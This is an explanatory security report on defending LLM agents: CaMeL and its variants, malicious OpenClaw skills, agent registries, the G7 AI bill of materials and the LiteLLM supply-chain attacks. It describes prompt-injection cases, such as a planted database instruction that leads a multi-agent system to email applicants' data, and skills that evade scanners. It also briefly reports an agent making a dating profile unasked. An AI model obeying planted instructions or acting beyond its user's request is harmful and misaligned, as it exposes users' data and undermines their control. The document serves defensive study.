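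Rewording an injected instruction does not help an attacker against CaMeL's planner, which never reads it. But most of CaMeL's results with zero successful attacks come from the benchmark's ready-made attacks, so they are no better as evidence than a filter's good score on the same benchmark. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that anyone can examine the design and work out which attacks it rules out.

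In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did adapt their attacks to the design. They built a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They could not make such an agent take a step outside its plan, but they could show it false content, such as a fake pop-up, that led it down a branch the planner had already written and on to a malicious site. They then added checks to detect the deception. As is usual with detectors, narrow checks raised few false alarms but missed attacks, and broader checks stopped the agent from doing useful work.

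A company can use a filter alongside CaMeL, since the filter may stop crude attacks before CaMeL has to ask the user anything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly argues for combining CaMeL with a sandbox. A sandbox that permits outgoing email cannot distinguish a legitimate message from one that carries stolen data, but CaMeL can check where the contents came from.

### Tasks that resist planning in advance

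CaMeL's planner has to write the program before it has seen any data, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the failed tasks. If a file refers to a second file, an ordinary agent can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program already includes that step. In several of the study's maintenance tasks, one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the program continued with the wrong data because it had already been written.

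The planner also needs a description of the exact form of each tool's output, because it writes code to handle results it never receives. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lacked this information, so both the original team and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it. They regard that as a modest job, done once for each set of tools. It would be a bigger job for a company whose tools come from many suppliers and change without notice.

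Foerster and colleagues reply that tasks depend less on fresh observation than they seem to, because a planner can prepare for the likely surprises. Their plans for screen-based tasks averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that a given run never used. On 109 tasks, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. Their claim that the design keeps up to 57 per cent of an unprotected agent's performance is based on the five-attempt figure, and a user who gives the agent one try would see about half of that.

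Some requests make the agent's actions depend entirely on untrusted text. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran it with the policies off, the planner wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file named. The plan was fixed, as CaMeL requires, but the file's contents could still determine which actions the agent took.

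Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose planner can mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular purpose. Randori solved 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't show whether such a payment is legitimate, because the user did tell the agent to trust the file. The system can refuse all payments of this kind or ask a person to review them.

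CaMeL also does not prevent the attack that kept a contract deadline out of an email summary. The quarantined model can omit the deadline without any forbidden tool call, so no policy applies. The interface could mark the summary as derived from untrusted text, but the deadline would still be missing.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this kind of loss. They recommend patterns that deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction matters little to a company with a short list of routine tasks, but it rules out much of what a company would buy a general assistant to do.

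### Policies that somebody has to write

Somebody has to write CaMeL's security rules as code, such as that a report is for the finance team only or that a password must come from the user. Nikolaou and colleagues found that AgentDojo's four small settings required 28 policies for tools that change something, and rules for labelling the output of 46 read-only tools. The rules have to be strict enough to stop attacks without blocking ordinary work.

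Writing policies is even harder for agents that use a screen. A policy for sending email can be based on the recipient, but a policy for clicking can only be based on a screen position, and a click at the same position might log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their agent without policies.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about the whole job. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team wants its agent to open an incident ticket and to resolve or escalate it before finishing. CaMeLoT can check such a rule by examining every path through the plan. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, it caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express.

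CaMeLoT can reduce the amount of rule-writing people do by having a language model propose rules based on the user's request. The model can only fill in a fixed set of forms, and ordinary software rejects any proposal that names an unknown tool. A person still has to decide what the company wants to forbid.

### Flows outside the tracking

CaMeL's interpreter protects only the data flows it tracks, and Garby and colleagues found three gaps. First, the interpreter marks a variable as secret when a secret causes it to change, but not when a secret causes it to stay the same, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Second, the interpreter treats untrusted text as trusted once the program inserts it into a longer text. Third, the software around the interpreter reruns failed programs. Whether a run fails can depend on a secret, so enough repeated runs could reveal the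 secret bit by bit.

An interpreter designed to address this comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that labelled data cannot escape in these ways. But the proof assumes that developers label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

CaMeL has a larger gap when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, the second read a database and the third sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, with the instruction in it, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its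 user, so it trusted the whole request, made the planted instruction part of its plan and sent the email.

Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label was lost between them because their connection could carry only plain text. Every attack that succeeded against teams of CaMeL agents in the larger test worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the connection two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data with its labels attached, and no attack succeeded after that. Their version extends CaMeL's interpreter, and they acknowledge that it inherits the gap involving unchanged variables.

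The developers in that experiment knew about all three agents, but an add-on that an employee installs without telling anyone has no labels or policies. Such installations happen at companies, and none of these 2026 studies describes CaMeL in daily use at one. Their results come from prototypes with a known list of tools.

### Whether publishing the design helps attackers

Any information about a system that CaMeL relies on could also interest an attacker. Cryptographers have long dealt with this worry. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers, including what is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, and a key is far easier to change than a whole system.

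The principle suits CaMeL, whose code is public, because reading the code doesn't make the planner any easier for an attacker to reach. Foerster and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the agent's task and tools and could roughly predict its plan, and that attacker still could not add a step. Publication also helped improve the design, since Garby and colleagues found two of the gaps by studying the interpreter, and Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT on the released code. A filter gains more from secrecy, because an attacker with a copy can privately test wordings until one passes.

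Knowing the design still helps an attacker. To lead an agent down a particular branch, the attacker must have a good guess at what the branches are, and Foerster and colleagues expect the attack to become harder as the guess has to be more exact. Their own attack targeted how agents dismiss cookie notices, a step so routine that an attacker could guess it without any documents. In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, details about the system or the victim made attacks only slightly more successful, although those attacks were crude by present standards.

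Kerckhoffs's principle gives no reason to publish keys, which for an agent include passwords and access tokens. Live configuration also deserves protection. Suppose the office assistant may email one supplier's staff without asking the user. An attacker who learned this would know whose mailbox to break into first. The design should stay secure even if the setting leaks, but publishing it would save attackers work without benefiting the company.

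Unpatched faults need to be kept secret for a limited time. If Aim had published EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it, anyone could have used the attack while customers had no way to block it.

A company's map of its own assistant can easily contain the design, the current settings and a list of known weaknesses. If the security team keeps these in separate documents, it can share the design with auditors, customers and outside researchers, and restrict the rest to the people who run the system.

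## Agents that nobody registered: OpenClaw and its add-ons

A company can apply labels, policies and access rules only to agents it knows about. In early 2026 many people installed their own agent, OpenClaw. It is a free, open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 as Warelay, and by 30 January he had renamed it four times. By February it had 228,000 stars on GitHub, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calls it the largest open-source agent framework. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations, but Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) also describes agents of this kind as "showing up fast" in company pilots.

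### What OpenClaw could reach

Users give OpenClaw tasks through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. The program runs under the user's account and sends text to a language model, usually one run by an outside company. It can open the user's files, use websites the browser is still logged in to, and act in any mail, chat or calendar account the user connects. It also stores access tokens in a folder on the computer where it runs.

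OpenClaw had few built-in security controls. Microsoft advised companies to treat it as untrusted code with lasting credentials and to keep it off ordinary work computers. It told companies that had to test OpenClaw to use a separate machine, dedicated accounts and non-sensitive data. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also warns of the limited controls but accepts that people can experiment with OpenClaw if they set it up carefully. Chinese authorities restricted its use at banks and state agencies in March. Version 2.0, released in August, made installation easier, but The Register reported that it left the sandbox off by default and stored passwords and keys unencrypted.

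Strangers could reach the agent in several ways, including through Moltbook, a social network where AI agents read each other's posts. Microsoft warned that a single post with a hidden instruction could reach many agents at once.

Another was OpenClaw's control interface, which would accept a server address from a link, connect to it without asking the user, and send it the user's access token. An attacker could then run commands on the user's computer after a single click on a malicious link. The researcher depthfirst disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-25253, in late January, and the maintainers fixed it on 30 January.

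Scanning the internet for control interfaces that accept outside connections would have undercounted the installations vulnerable to this flaw. As Bhardwaj explains, the attack also worked on installations that accepted connections only from their own computer, because the user's browser made the connection outwards.

### Why the agent looks like its user

Suppose the colleague in finance installs OpenClaw on her work laptop and connects it to her work mailbox to chase unpaid invoices. The agent opens the mailbox with a token issued to her, from her laptop, over the company's network. It reads forty emails and sends six while she is at lunch, and the mail server records all of this as her activity. Ordinary mail programs also fetch messages quickly and at night, so unusual speed or odd hours might raise suspicion but would not prove that an agent was responsible.

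An attacker who takes control of the agent is even harder to notice. Microsoft describes how someone with the agent's tokens can use the same standard interfaces as the agent, so the activity resembles legitimate automation. The employer, which can't yet separate the agent's activity from the employee's, would also have to pick out the attacker's.

The user may not know what the agent is doing either. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, found that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches, though he had not explicitly asked it to.

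Sharing a login also makes it harder to stop an agent. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* recommends that companies be able to suspend an agent and end its processes without interrupting the user's session. If the finance colleague's agent uses her token, cancelling the token cuts her off too. To stop only the agent, the security team has to find the program on her laptop.

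### Add-ons written in plain language

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that change what the agent does. A skill for chasing invoices might explain when to write to a customer, which tool to use and how firm to be. In early 2026 anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, without a formal review, a signature or a declaration of what the skill needed to access. Users installed a skill with a single command, and it ran with all the agent's permissions.

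Scanners built for program code look for files that resemble known malware or contain suspicious commands, so they can miss a skill whose harm comes from its written instructions to the agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one called money-radar, which offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from a website and recommend them using the links provided. The links contained tracking codes that earned the publisher a commission.

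A scanner would find a page of Chinese text and a short command that downloads a list. An honest comparison service might publish much the same thing, so judging the skill requires knowing who profits and what users have been told. The publisher could also change the list after the scan, which would change the agent's advice. Checking the web address would have been more useful here, because the domain had already appeared in other attacks.

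Many other skills directed users to malware hosted elsewhere. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes a campaign in which the skill itself contained only advice to install a "prerequisite", another program that the user supposedly needed first. Windows users downloaded a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not inspect. Mac users copied a command from a website. The command fetched a second script, which fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to servers.

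Some newer scanners use a language model, which can interpret the meaning of such advice, but Bhardwaj points out that text can be written to fool the model. Cisco's scanner searches for known patterns, and its documentation warns that "no findings does not mean no risk".

Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, checks whether a skill could use resources beyond those it declares. On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, it raised no false alarms but missed about 20 malicious skills, judging by its overall score. The part of the analysis that follows data through a skill caught nothing that a search for known patterns had missed. Bhardwaj built both the tool and the test set, so the result needs an outside check.

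### How many add-ons were malicious

Koi, a security company, made the most detailed early count of malicious skills on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent belonging to Koi researcher Oren Yomtov helped audit every skill there, and Yomtov confirmed each finding. Confirming the findings guards against false alarms but would not catch malicious skills that the audit missed.

Unit 42 cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security company, and later looked for malicious skills that had got past ClawHub's new scanners. Bhardwaj cites a count by the Chinese security company Antiy and a study of several marketplaces.

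| Who counted | Sample | Malicious skills | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1–2 February 2026 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341, of which 335 came from one campaign | A way for users to report skills, followed by automatic scanning |
| Koi, by 16 February | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 | Automatic scanning |
| Bitdefender, early February | Skills from the first weeks; number not given by Unit 42 | About 17 per cent | Automatic scanning |
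| Antiy | ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 packages | Not reported by Bhardwaj |
| Research study, February | 98,380 skills on several platforms | 157 confirmed | Not reported by Bhardwaj |
| Unit 42, February to May | Skills still available despite scanning; number examined not given | 5 | Accounts banned and skills deleted |

The share of skills judged malicious ranges from 0.16 per cent in the study of several platforms to about 17 per cent in Bitdefender's sample. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team examined and how much proof it required before calling a skill malicious. Antiy's count covers the repository's history, so it can include packages that users could no longer install. In Koi's counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell from 12 to about 8 per cent because the marketplace grew faster.

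These figures all count listings, so they don't show how many people installed a malicious skill. They also count repeated copies of the same thing separately. Koi's total includes 28 near-identical "auto-updaters" and 29 skills whose names imitate ClawHub's own. Another study Bhardwaj cites found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of 42,447 skills, but a vulnerability is usually a mistake, so that figure isn't comparable with the counts of malicious skills.

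Most of these counts come from security companies, which earn money when customers worry about malicious skills. Koi's post promotes its paid product and a free skill, Clawdex, that checks other skills against Koi's list. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product too, so its Unit 42 team is not an independent check on Koi. Still, Koi published the names of the skills and the digital fingerprints of the malware, so others can test its claims. Unit 42 also notes that Trend Micro separately found skills spreading Atomic Stealer. There is much stronger evidence that the campaign exists than there is for its size.

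The maintainers reacted within about a week. Secure Blink's *OpenClaw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills in Major Supply Chain Attack* dates the first malicious uploads to 27–29 January and Steinberger's reporting feature to 2–3 February. ClawHub then added automatic checks by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and by its own scanner, ClawScan.

The five skills Unit 42 found had got past these checks. One began with a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had publicly identified this skill in March, yet it was still available in mid-May with a clean result from VirusTotal. Another passed ClawHub's audit although it used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the more than 300 skills in the original campaign. In June, ClawHub announced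 that NVIDIA would help with screening.

### How many organisations have a list of their agents

An employer worried about such skills first has to find out who runs OpenClaw. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), published on 24 February, presents a survey on whether organisations keep a list of their agents:

| State of the registry | Share of organisations |
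|---|---|
| Updated in real time | 21% |
| Kept, but not in real time | 32% |
| Planned within a year | 32% |
| None | 8% |
| Unsure | 9% |

The shares add up to 102 per cent, presumably because of rounding. The alliance's article gives neither the number of respondents nor the date of the survey, so the precision of the figures is unclear. Strata, which sells identity-management software, commissioned the survey and benefits if companies decide their current records are inadequate.

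Even an up-to-date registry may cover only some of the agents. When asked where they kept their lists, 60 per cent of organisations named a custom or standalone database and 42 per cent named the system that manages their logins. Only 28 per cent said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in every environment.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, published on 28 April 2026, reports a newer survey in which 68 per cent of organisations claimed high visibility into their agents and 82 per cent had discovered at least one unknown agent or automated workflow in the past year. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least half of them gave both answers. This suggests that a company's confidence in its list of agents is weak evidence that the list is complete. The two answers do not strictly conflict, however,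 since an organisation with good visibility is more likely to find unknown agents.

The second survey was a joint project with Token Security, another company with a product to sell. Figures from other companies concern AI tools in general. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* reports research by Malwarebytes' ThreatDown, in which 74 per cent of organisations had more AI tools running than they expected. *How C-suite leaders are taming shadow AI* (Prince, 2026), an article for the identity company Okta, quotes a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI services. Gartner is further removed from the sale of agent security, but using a public AI service, such as a chatbot, does not necessarily involve running an agent.

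### Four ways to look for agents

Security teams can look for unregistered agents in network traffic, devices, login grants and the records of agent-building platforms. The table lists the limits of each method.

| Method | What can reveal an agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Requests to a model provider, or to sites that a skill contacts | Agents on home networks, agents whose model runs on the same computer, and traffic that looks like an approved AI tool's |
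| Device scans | The agent's program, its installation commands or an unexpected open port | Personal computers, renamed copies and sandboxes that the scanner cannot inspect |
| Login grants | An application with permission to act in a user's name | Agents that use a password, a copied key or an open browser session |
| Platform registries | Agents that people built on that platform | Agents built or installed anywhere else |

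Microsoft published searches that customers of its security products can run, covering device scans and login grants. The basic device search looks through 30 days of records for programs or commands containing "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot". It leaves out OpenClaw's two earliest names, Warelay and CLAWDIS, and would miss a modified copy under a new name. Other searches look for newly installed skills, network ports the agent has opened, and an agent starting a command line or a download tool. These reveal more about what an agent is doing, but most also start from the same three names.

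Sandboxes can hide agents from device scans. In *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*, kenhuangus describes a sandboxed coding assistant that had live access to a company's production code, kept a memory between sessions and sent data to an outside model. Somebody had presumably chosen the sandbox to make the assistant safer, but the company's security tools detected none of this.

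Microsoft's search for login grants lists high-privilege applications and shows how many users consented to each and whether an administrator did. It would find the finance colleague's agent if she had connected her mailbox through an OAuth grant with broad permissions. The search requires an optional Microsoft feature and covers only accounts the company manages.

Platform registries are most useful for the many agents that employees build with approved tools. In the Cloud Security Alliance's April survey, unexpected agents most often turned up in internal automation, language model platforms, online business software with built-in automation, and developer-made workflows. Creating an agent in these places takes minutes and may not feel like installing software.

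A registry may also go out of date without anyone creating a new agent. Okoone's *Why AI governance must continue after product approval* points out that an agent inside an approved application can extend its access through the permissions and connections its users already have. The registry would still list the application as approved.

The methods work best together, because an agent that one misses may show up in another. If the finance colleague runs OpenClaw on her managed work laptop, a device scan will probably find it. If she runs it on her computer at home and lets it use webmail through her open browser, all four methods can miss it. The best remaining clue is the mail server's login records, which may show a device the company does not manage.

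### Refusing any agent that is not in the registry

A company can try to block unknown agents instead of searching for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend that developers give each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys. The company then keeps a trusted registry that ties each identity to approved roles, and its systems refuse any agent or key missing from the registry.

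Suppose a developer at the company builds an agent to pay invoices and gives it a new key. When the agent requests a list of suppliers from the payment system, the system doesn't find the key in the registry and rejects the request. The developer then has to register the agent, which forces somebody to decide what it may do. If the agent later misbehaves, the company can cancel its key without locking out any employee.

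The finance colleague's OpenClaw presents her token instead of a key of its own, and the mail server correctly identifies the token as an employee's. The server cannot tell that the request came from an agent, so the registry rule has no effect. Requiring a fingerprint or a security key at login would not solve this, because she would pass the check herself and the agent would then use her session.

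The company can make this harder by accepting logins only from managed devices, allowing only approved programs on those devices and requiring an administrator's consent before an application receives powerful permissions. Microsoft recommends administrator consent, controls on installation and short-lived tokens. Together these measures would stop OpenClaw on the home computer and probably on the work laptop. They would also inconvenience people who read work email on their own phones and developers who install new programs every week. They might not stop an agent that acts inside an approved application with the user's existing permissions.

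A strict registry might encourage employees to run unregistered agents. An employee who waits three weeks for approval has a reason to run an agent under her own login, which works immediately. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to let experimentation continue, but to record an owner, a purpose and a permission review whenever somebody creates an agent. That is more likely to work if registration is quick.

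The Five Eyes agencies also tell organisations to compare the registry periodically with the agents that are running. An organisation can get a list of running agents only by searching its networks, devices, grants and platforms. An unregistered agent that those searches miss will be absent from both lists, so the comparison won't reveal it.

If the finance colleague did register her OpenClaw, the entry might list her name, the laptop and permission to read invoices. She could install a new skill that afternoon without the entry changing.

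## A list of components for AI systems: the G7 proposal

A registry entry can record who owns an agent and what it may do, but it won't show that one of the agent's software packages has a known flaw. Companies track packages with a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages in a program and their versions. When researchers find a flaw in a package, a company can search its SBOMs for the name and version instead of asking every team whether it uses that package.

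In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries recommended what a list of an AI system's components should contain. Because an AI system is also software, their "SBOM for AI" builds on an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), adding information about models, training data and the flow of data between components.

### Authors and legal status

The Italian and German agencies jointly led the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group in preparing the document. The group published an outline in June 2025, and its experts worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026. The two lead agencies published the document with the agencies of France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, in collaboration with the European Commission. ANSSI, the French agency, announced it in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), dated 13 May.

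The recommendations are voluntary, but the group notes that some countries may already require parts of the list through other laws, or may do so later. It leaves the technical details of producing a list to others.

### The seven clusters

The document describes 50 elements, or kinds of entry, and sorts them into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, with which tool and at what stage of building the software |
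| System | 9 | The system's name, version, components, data flows and purpose |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, training, known weaknesses and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Where data came from, what it contains and how sensitive it is |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and where to find known vulnerabilities |
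| Performance | 2 | Security test results and measures such as uptime |

The system cluster matters most for agents. Its "system components" element covers models, databases and other software tools, so an MCP server or a memory store would belong there. The "system data flow" element describes how data moves between components. The group's examples include links to outside services, protocols for communication between agents, and two-way connections such as web searches.

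A reviewer could use a detailed data flow entry to see where untrusted input meets private data. The group also accepts a link to a description kept elsewhere, so a supplier could link to a web page and later change the page without changing the list.

Two other elements help with software supply chains. The dependency relationship records which component includes which, so a company can find a package that arrived inside another package. The generation context records whether the list was made before, during or after the build, the process that turns source code into a running program. A list made before the build may show only which versions of a component the program would accept, while one made afterwards can show which version it received.

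### An inventory for the office assistant

Suppose the company built its office assistant itself, using a model that an outside provider runs. A shortened inventory might look like this:

| Cluster | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, date and context | Internal software team; 23 March 2026, 18:00 UTC; after build |
| System | Name and version | Office assistant 2.3 |
| System | Components | Hosted language model; LiteLLM 1.82.6 (`pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6`); email, file, chat and web tools; memory database |
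| System | Data flow, inward | Incoming email, supplier folder and web pages → model |
| System | Data flow, internal | Mailbox, company files and memory → model |
| System | Data flow, outward | Model → email, chat with outside guests and web requests |
| Models | Name and producer | Example Model 4, from Example AI |
| Models | Hash | Unknown |
| Datasets | Provenance | Provider's published summary of its training data |
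| Infrastructure | Software | Python 3.13 on a company server |
| Security | Controls | Employee login; filter for injected instructions |
| Performance | Uptime | 99.5 per cent over the past month |

The hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The company can't compute one for the model because it never receives the model's files. The group says to enter "unknown" in such a case. Anyone who rents a model this way will have the same gap.

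The data flow rows list three untrusted inputs, three private stores and three outward channels, which is enough to work out the 27 possible paths for data theft. They don't show how much access the file tool's credential grants. The team could mention this under security controls, but no element specifically requires it.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM, listed among the assistant's components, is an open-source library that routes an application's requests to different AI models. It often runs where the keys for those models are stored, which makes it an attractive target.

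The attack began with Trivy, a program that checks software for vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the criminal group TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system installed it automatically. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain why this was so damaging. Their build system didn't hold Trivy to a fixed version, and all its steps shared one environment that contained long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. Trivy could therefore read all of those passwords, though it needed none of them.

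On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which developers install Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the malicious code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and other secrets stored in a program's settings. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

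According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the code in version 1.82.7 ran only when an application loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, so developers who used only the library were safe. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran whenever Python started, including during installation. A bug in that file made it launch copies of itself until the computer was overloaded, which is how people noticed the attack.

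The maintainers wrote that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch counted 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI operates the site, and it says the first report arrived 79 minutes after the upload and the quarantine followed 72 minutes later. A company checking its own systems should use the longer window. The maintainers' advice covers that window, since they tell anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying an exact version to check installations made up to 16:00 UTC.

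Some users were safe regardless of when they installed LiteLLM. The malicious code never entered its public source code, and the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, used specific, unchanging versions of its dependencies.

### Testing the inventory on the compromise

Suppose the company rebuilt its office assistant at 12:30 UTC on 24 March. The assistant's code didn't specify a version of LiteLLM, so the installer downloaded the newest, 1.82.8. The inventory from the previous evening still lists 1.82.6, and an employee who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the company was safe. An employee who checked only the 40-minute window the maintainers gave would make the same mistake.

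If the build system had produced a new inventory at 12:30, the company could have found the problem automatically. The vulnerability database OSV identifies the package as `pkg:pypi/litellm`, the same form the inventory uses. A program can compare the inventory with OSV and report the office assistant, along with every other system that contains a malicious version. This works only after somebody has discovered the attack and published an advisory. Nobody reported the attack to PyPI in the first 79 minutes, so during that time the comparison would have found nothing, even with a perfect inventory.

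Inventories are especially useful when LiteLLM is installed as a dependency of another package, because developers who install that package might never have heard of LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88 per cent) would have allowed a malicious version to be installed.

Once the company knows that it installed version 1.82.8, its investigators need other records:

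| Question | Does the inventory answer it? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Did we install a malicious version? | Yes, if it is current | Build logs |
| Which systems contain it? | Yes, if every system has an inventory | Searches of servers and employees' computers |
| Did the malicious code run? | Partly, because the version shows what would trigger it | Files left by the malware and records of running programs |
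| Which credentials could it read? | No | Settings of the affected computer |
| Did it send them out? | No | Network logs |
| What did those credentials open, and has anyone used them? | No | Permissions and login records at each service |

The maintainers sensibly told users to replace every credential on an affected system, but users can do that only if somebody knows which credentials were there. An attacker can log in with a stolen key while it remains valid, and removing LiteLLM doesn't cancel it, as the security company CloudSEK warns in ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*.

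The AI company Mercor had to keep investigating after it knew that the attack had affected it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Mercor had confirmed it was affected and that outside investigators were at work. Unconfirmed reports claimed that the attackers had obtained its customers' data. Finding out whether they had would require much more than a list of packages.

By August the security company Hudson Rock had obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data, Help Net Security reported. The company linked 118,829 captures from build servers to 2,488 corporate domains. Many other files contained passwords and keys with nothing to identify their owners, so some organisations may have lost credentials without knowing it. CloudSEK counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations but cautioned that exposure didn't prove attackers had broken into them.

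An inventory can also be too narrow if it covers only the finished product and not the build servers. A team might install LiteLLM on a build server to run an automated test and leave it out of the product. The product's inventory would correctly omit LiteLLM, even though the malware had read every password on the server. LiteLLM had the same problem with Trivy, which wasn't part of the library that users installed but could still expose the publishing credentials.

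### Autonomy and authority

The G7 group considered adding an element for an AI system's autonomy, meaning how far it can make decisions by itself. The group recognised that this could help people judge the effect of a compromise, especially with agents, but decided against a separate element. It noted that countries might deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements.

The omission makes the lists of very different agents look alike. A version of the office assistant that drafts emails for approval could have the same components and data flows as a version that sends them immediately. If an attacker planted an instruction to send the contract in a supplier's email, an employee might catch it when reviewing the first version's draft, but the second version would send the contract without review.

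A list that recorded only an agent's autonomy would still omit what its credentials allow. A second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, depended on such a credential. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis. In May, somebody had accidentally published the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform for running agents. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The platform needed a GitHub token only to propose changes to code, but it held one that belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to every repository.

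The attacker used the master key to take the token on 10 October, then obtained similar tokens belonging to two engineers. On 21 October the attacker published a malicious version, 1.107.0, using one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed a rule that only an account tied to a particular device could approve releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one.

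An inventory of the agent platform might have listed GitHub among its outside services, but to recognise the danger, a reviewer would also have needed to know whose token the platform held and what it could do. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the day after the attack, LiteLLM still suspected that the attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability. A list of components and their known flaws could easily have supported that suspicion.

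Unlike in March, this attack also compromised the official Docker images, including the one labelled "latest". An inventory that recorded only "LiteLLM, latest" would not have changed when the image's contents went from safe to malicious and back.

### Lists designed for agents

Researchers have proposed bills of materials that include some of the missing information. Chu's survey comes with an Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM), made up of a file format, a program that checks whether a list follows the format, and 12 unit tests. The tests check whether the software works as intended, but they don't show whether an ABOM would help a company find an attack.

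#### AgentRiskBOM

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a list of what an agent is allowed to do. The list links to existing bills of materials for software and models and adds fields for the agent's authority. These include its level of autonomy, the most dangerous tool it can use, the scope of its credentials, the actions that need human approval and whether there is an emergency stop. Other fields cover what the agent remembers, how it delegates work to other agents and which of its actions are logged. The list can also store hashes of the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, which reveal changes to the text without publishing it.

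For the office assistant, an AgentRiskBOM could record that the file credential opens every folder and that the assistant may email new recipients without approval. If a developer later removed an approval step, software could compare the old and new lists and stop the release until somebody reviewed the change. Dutta and Moharir call such changes "authority drift", which can happen without any change to the model or the software packages.

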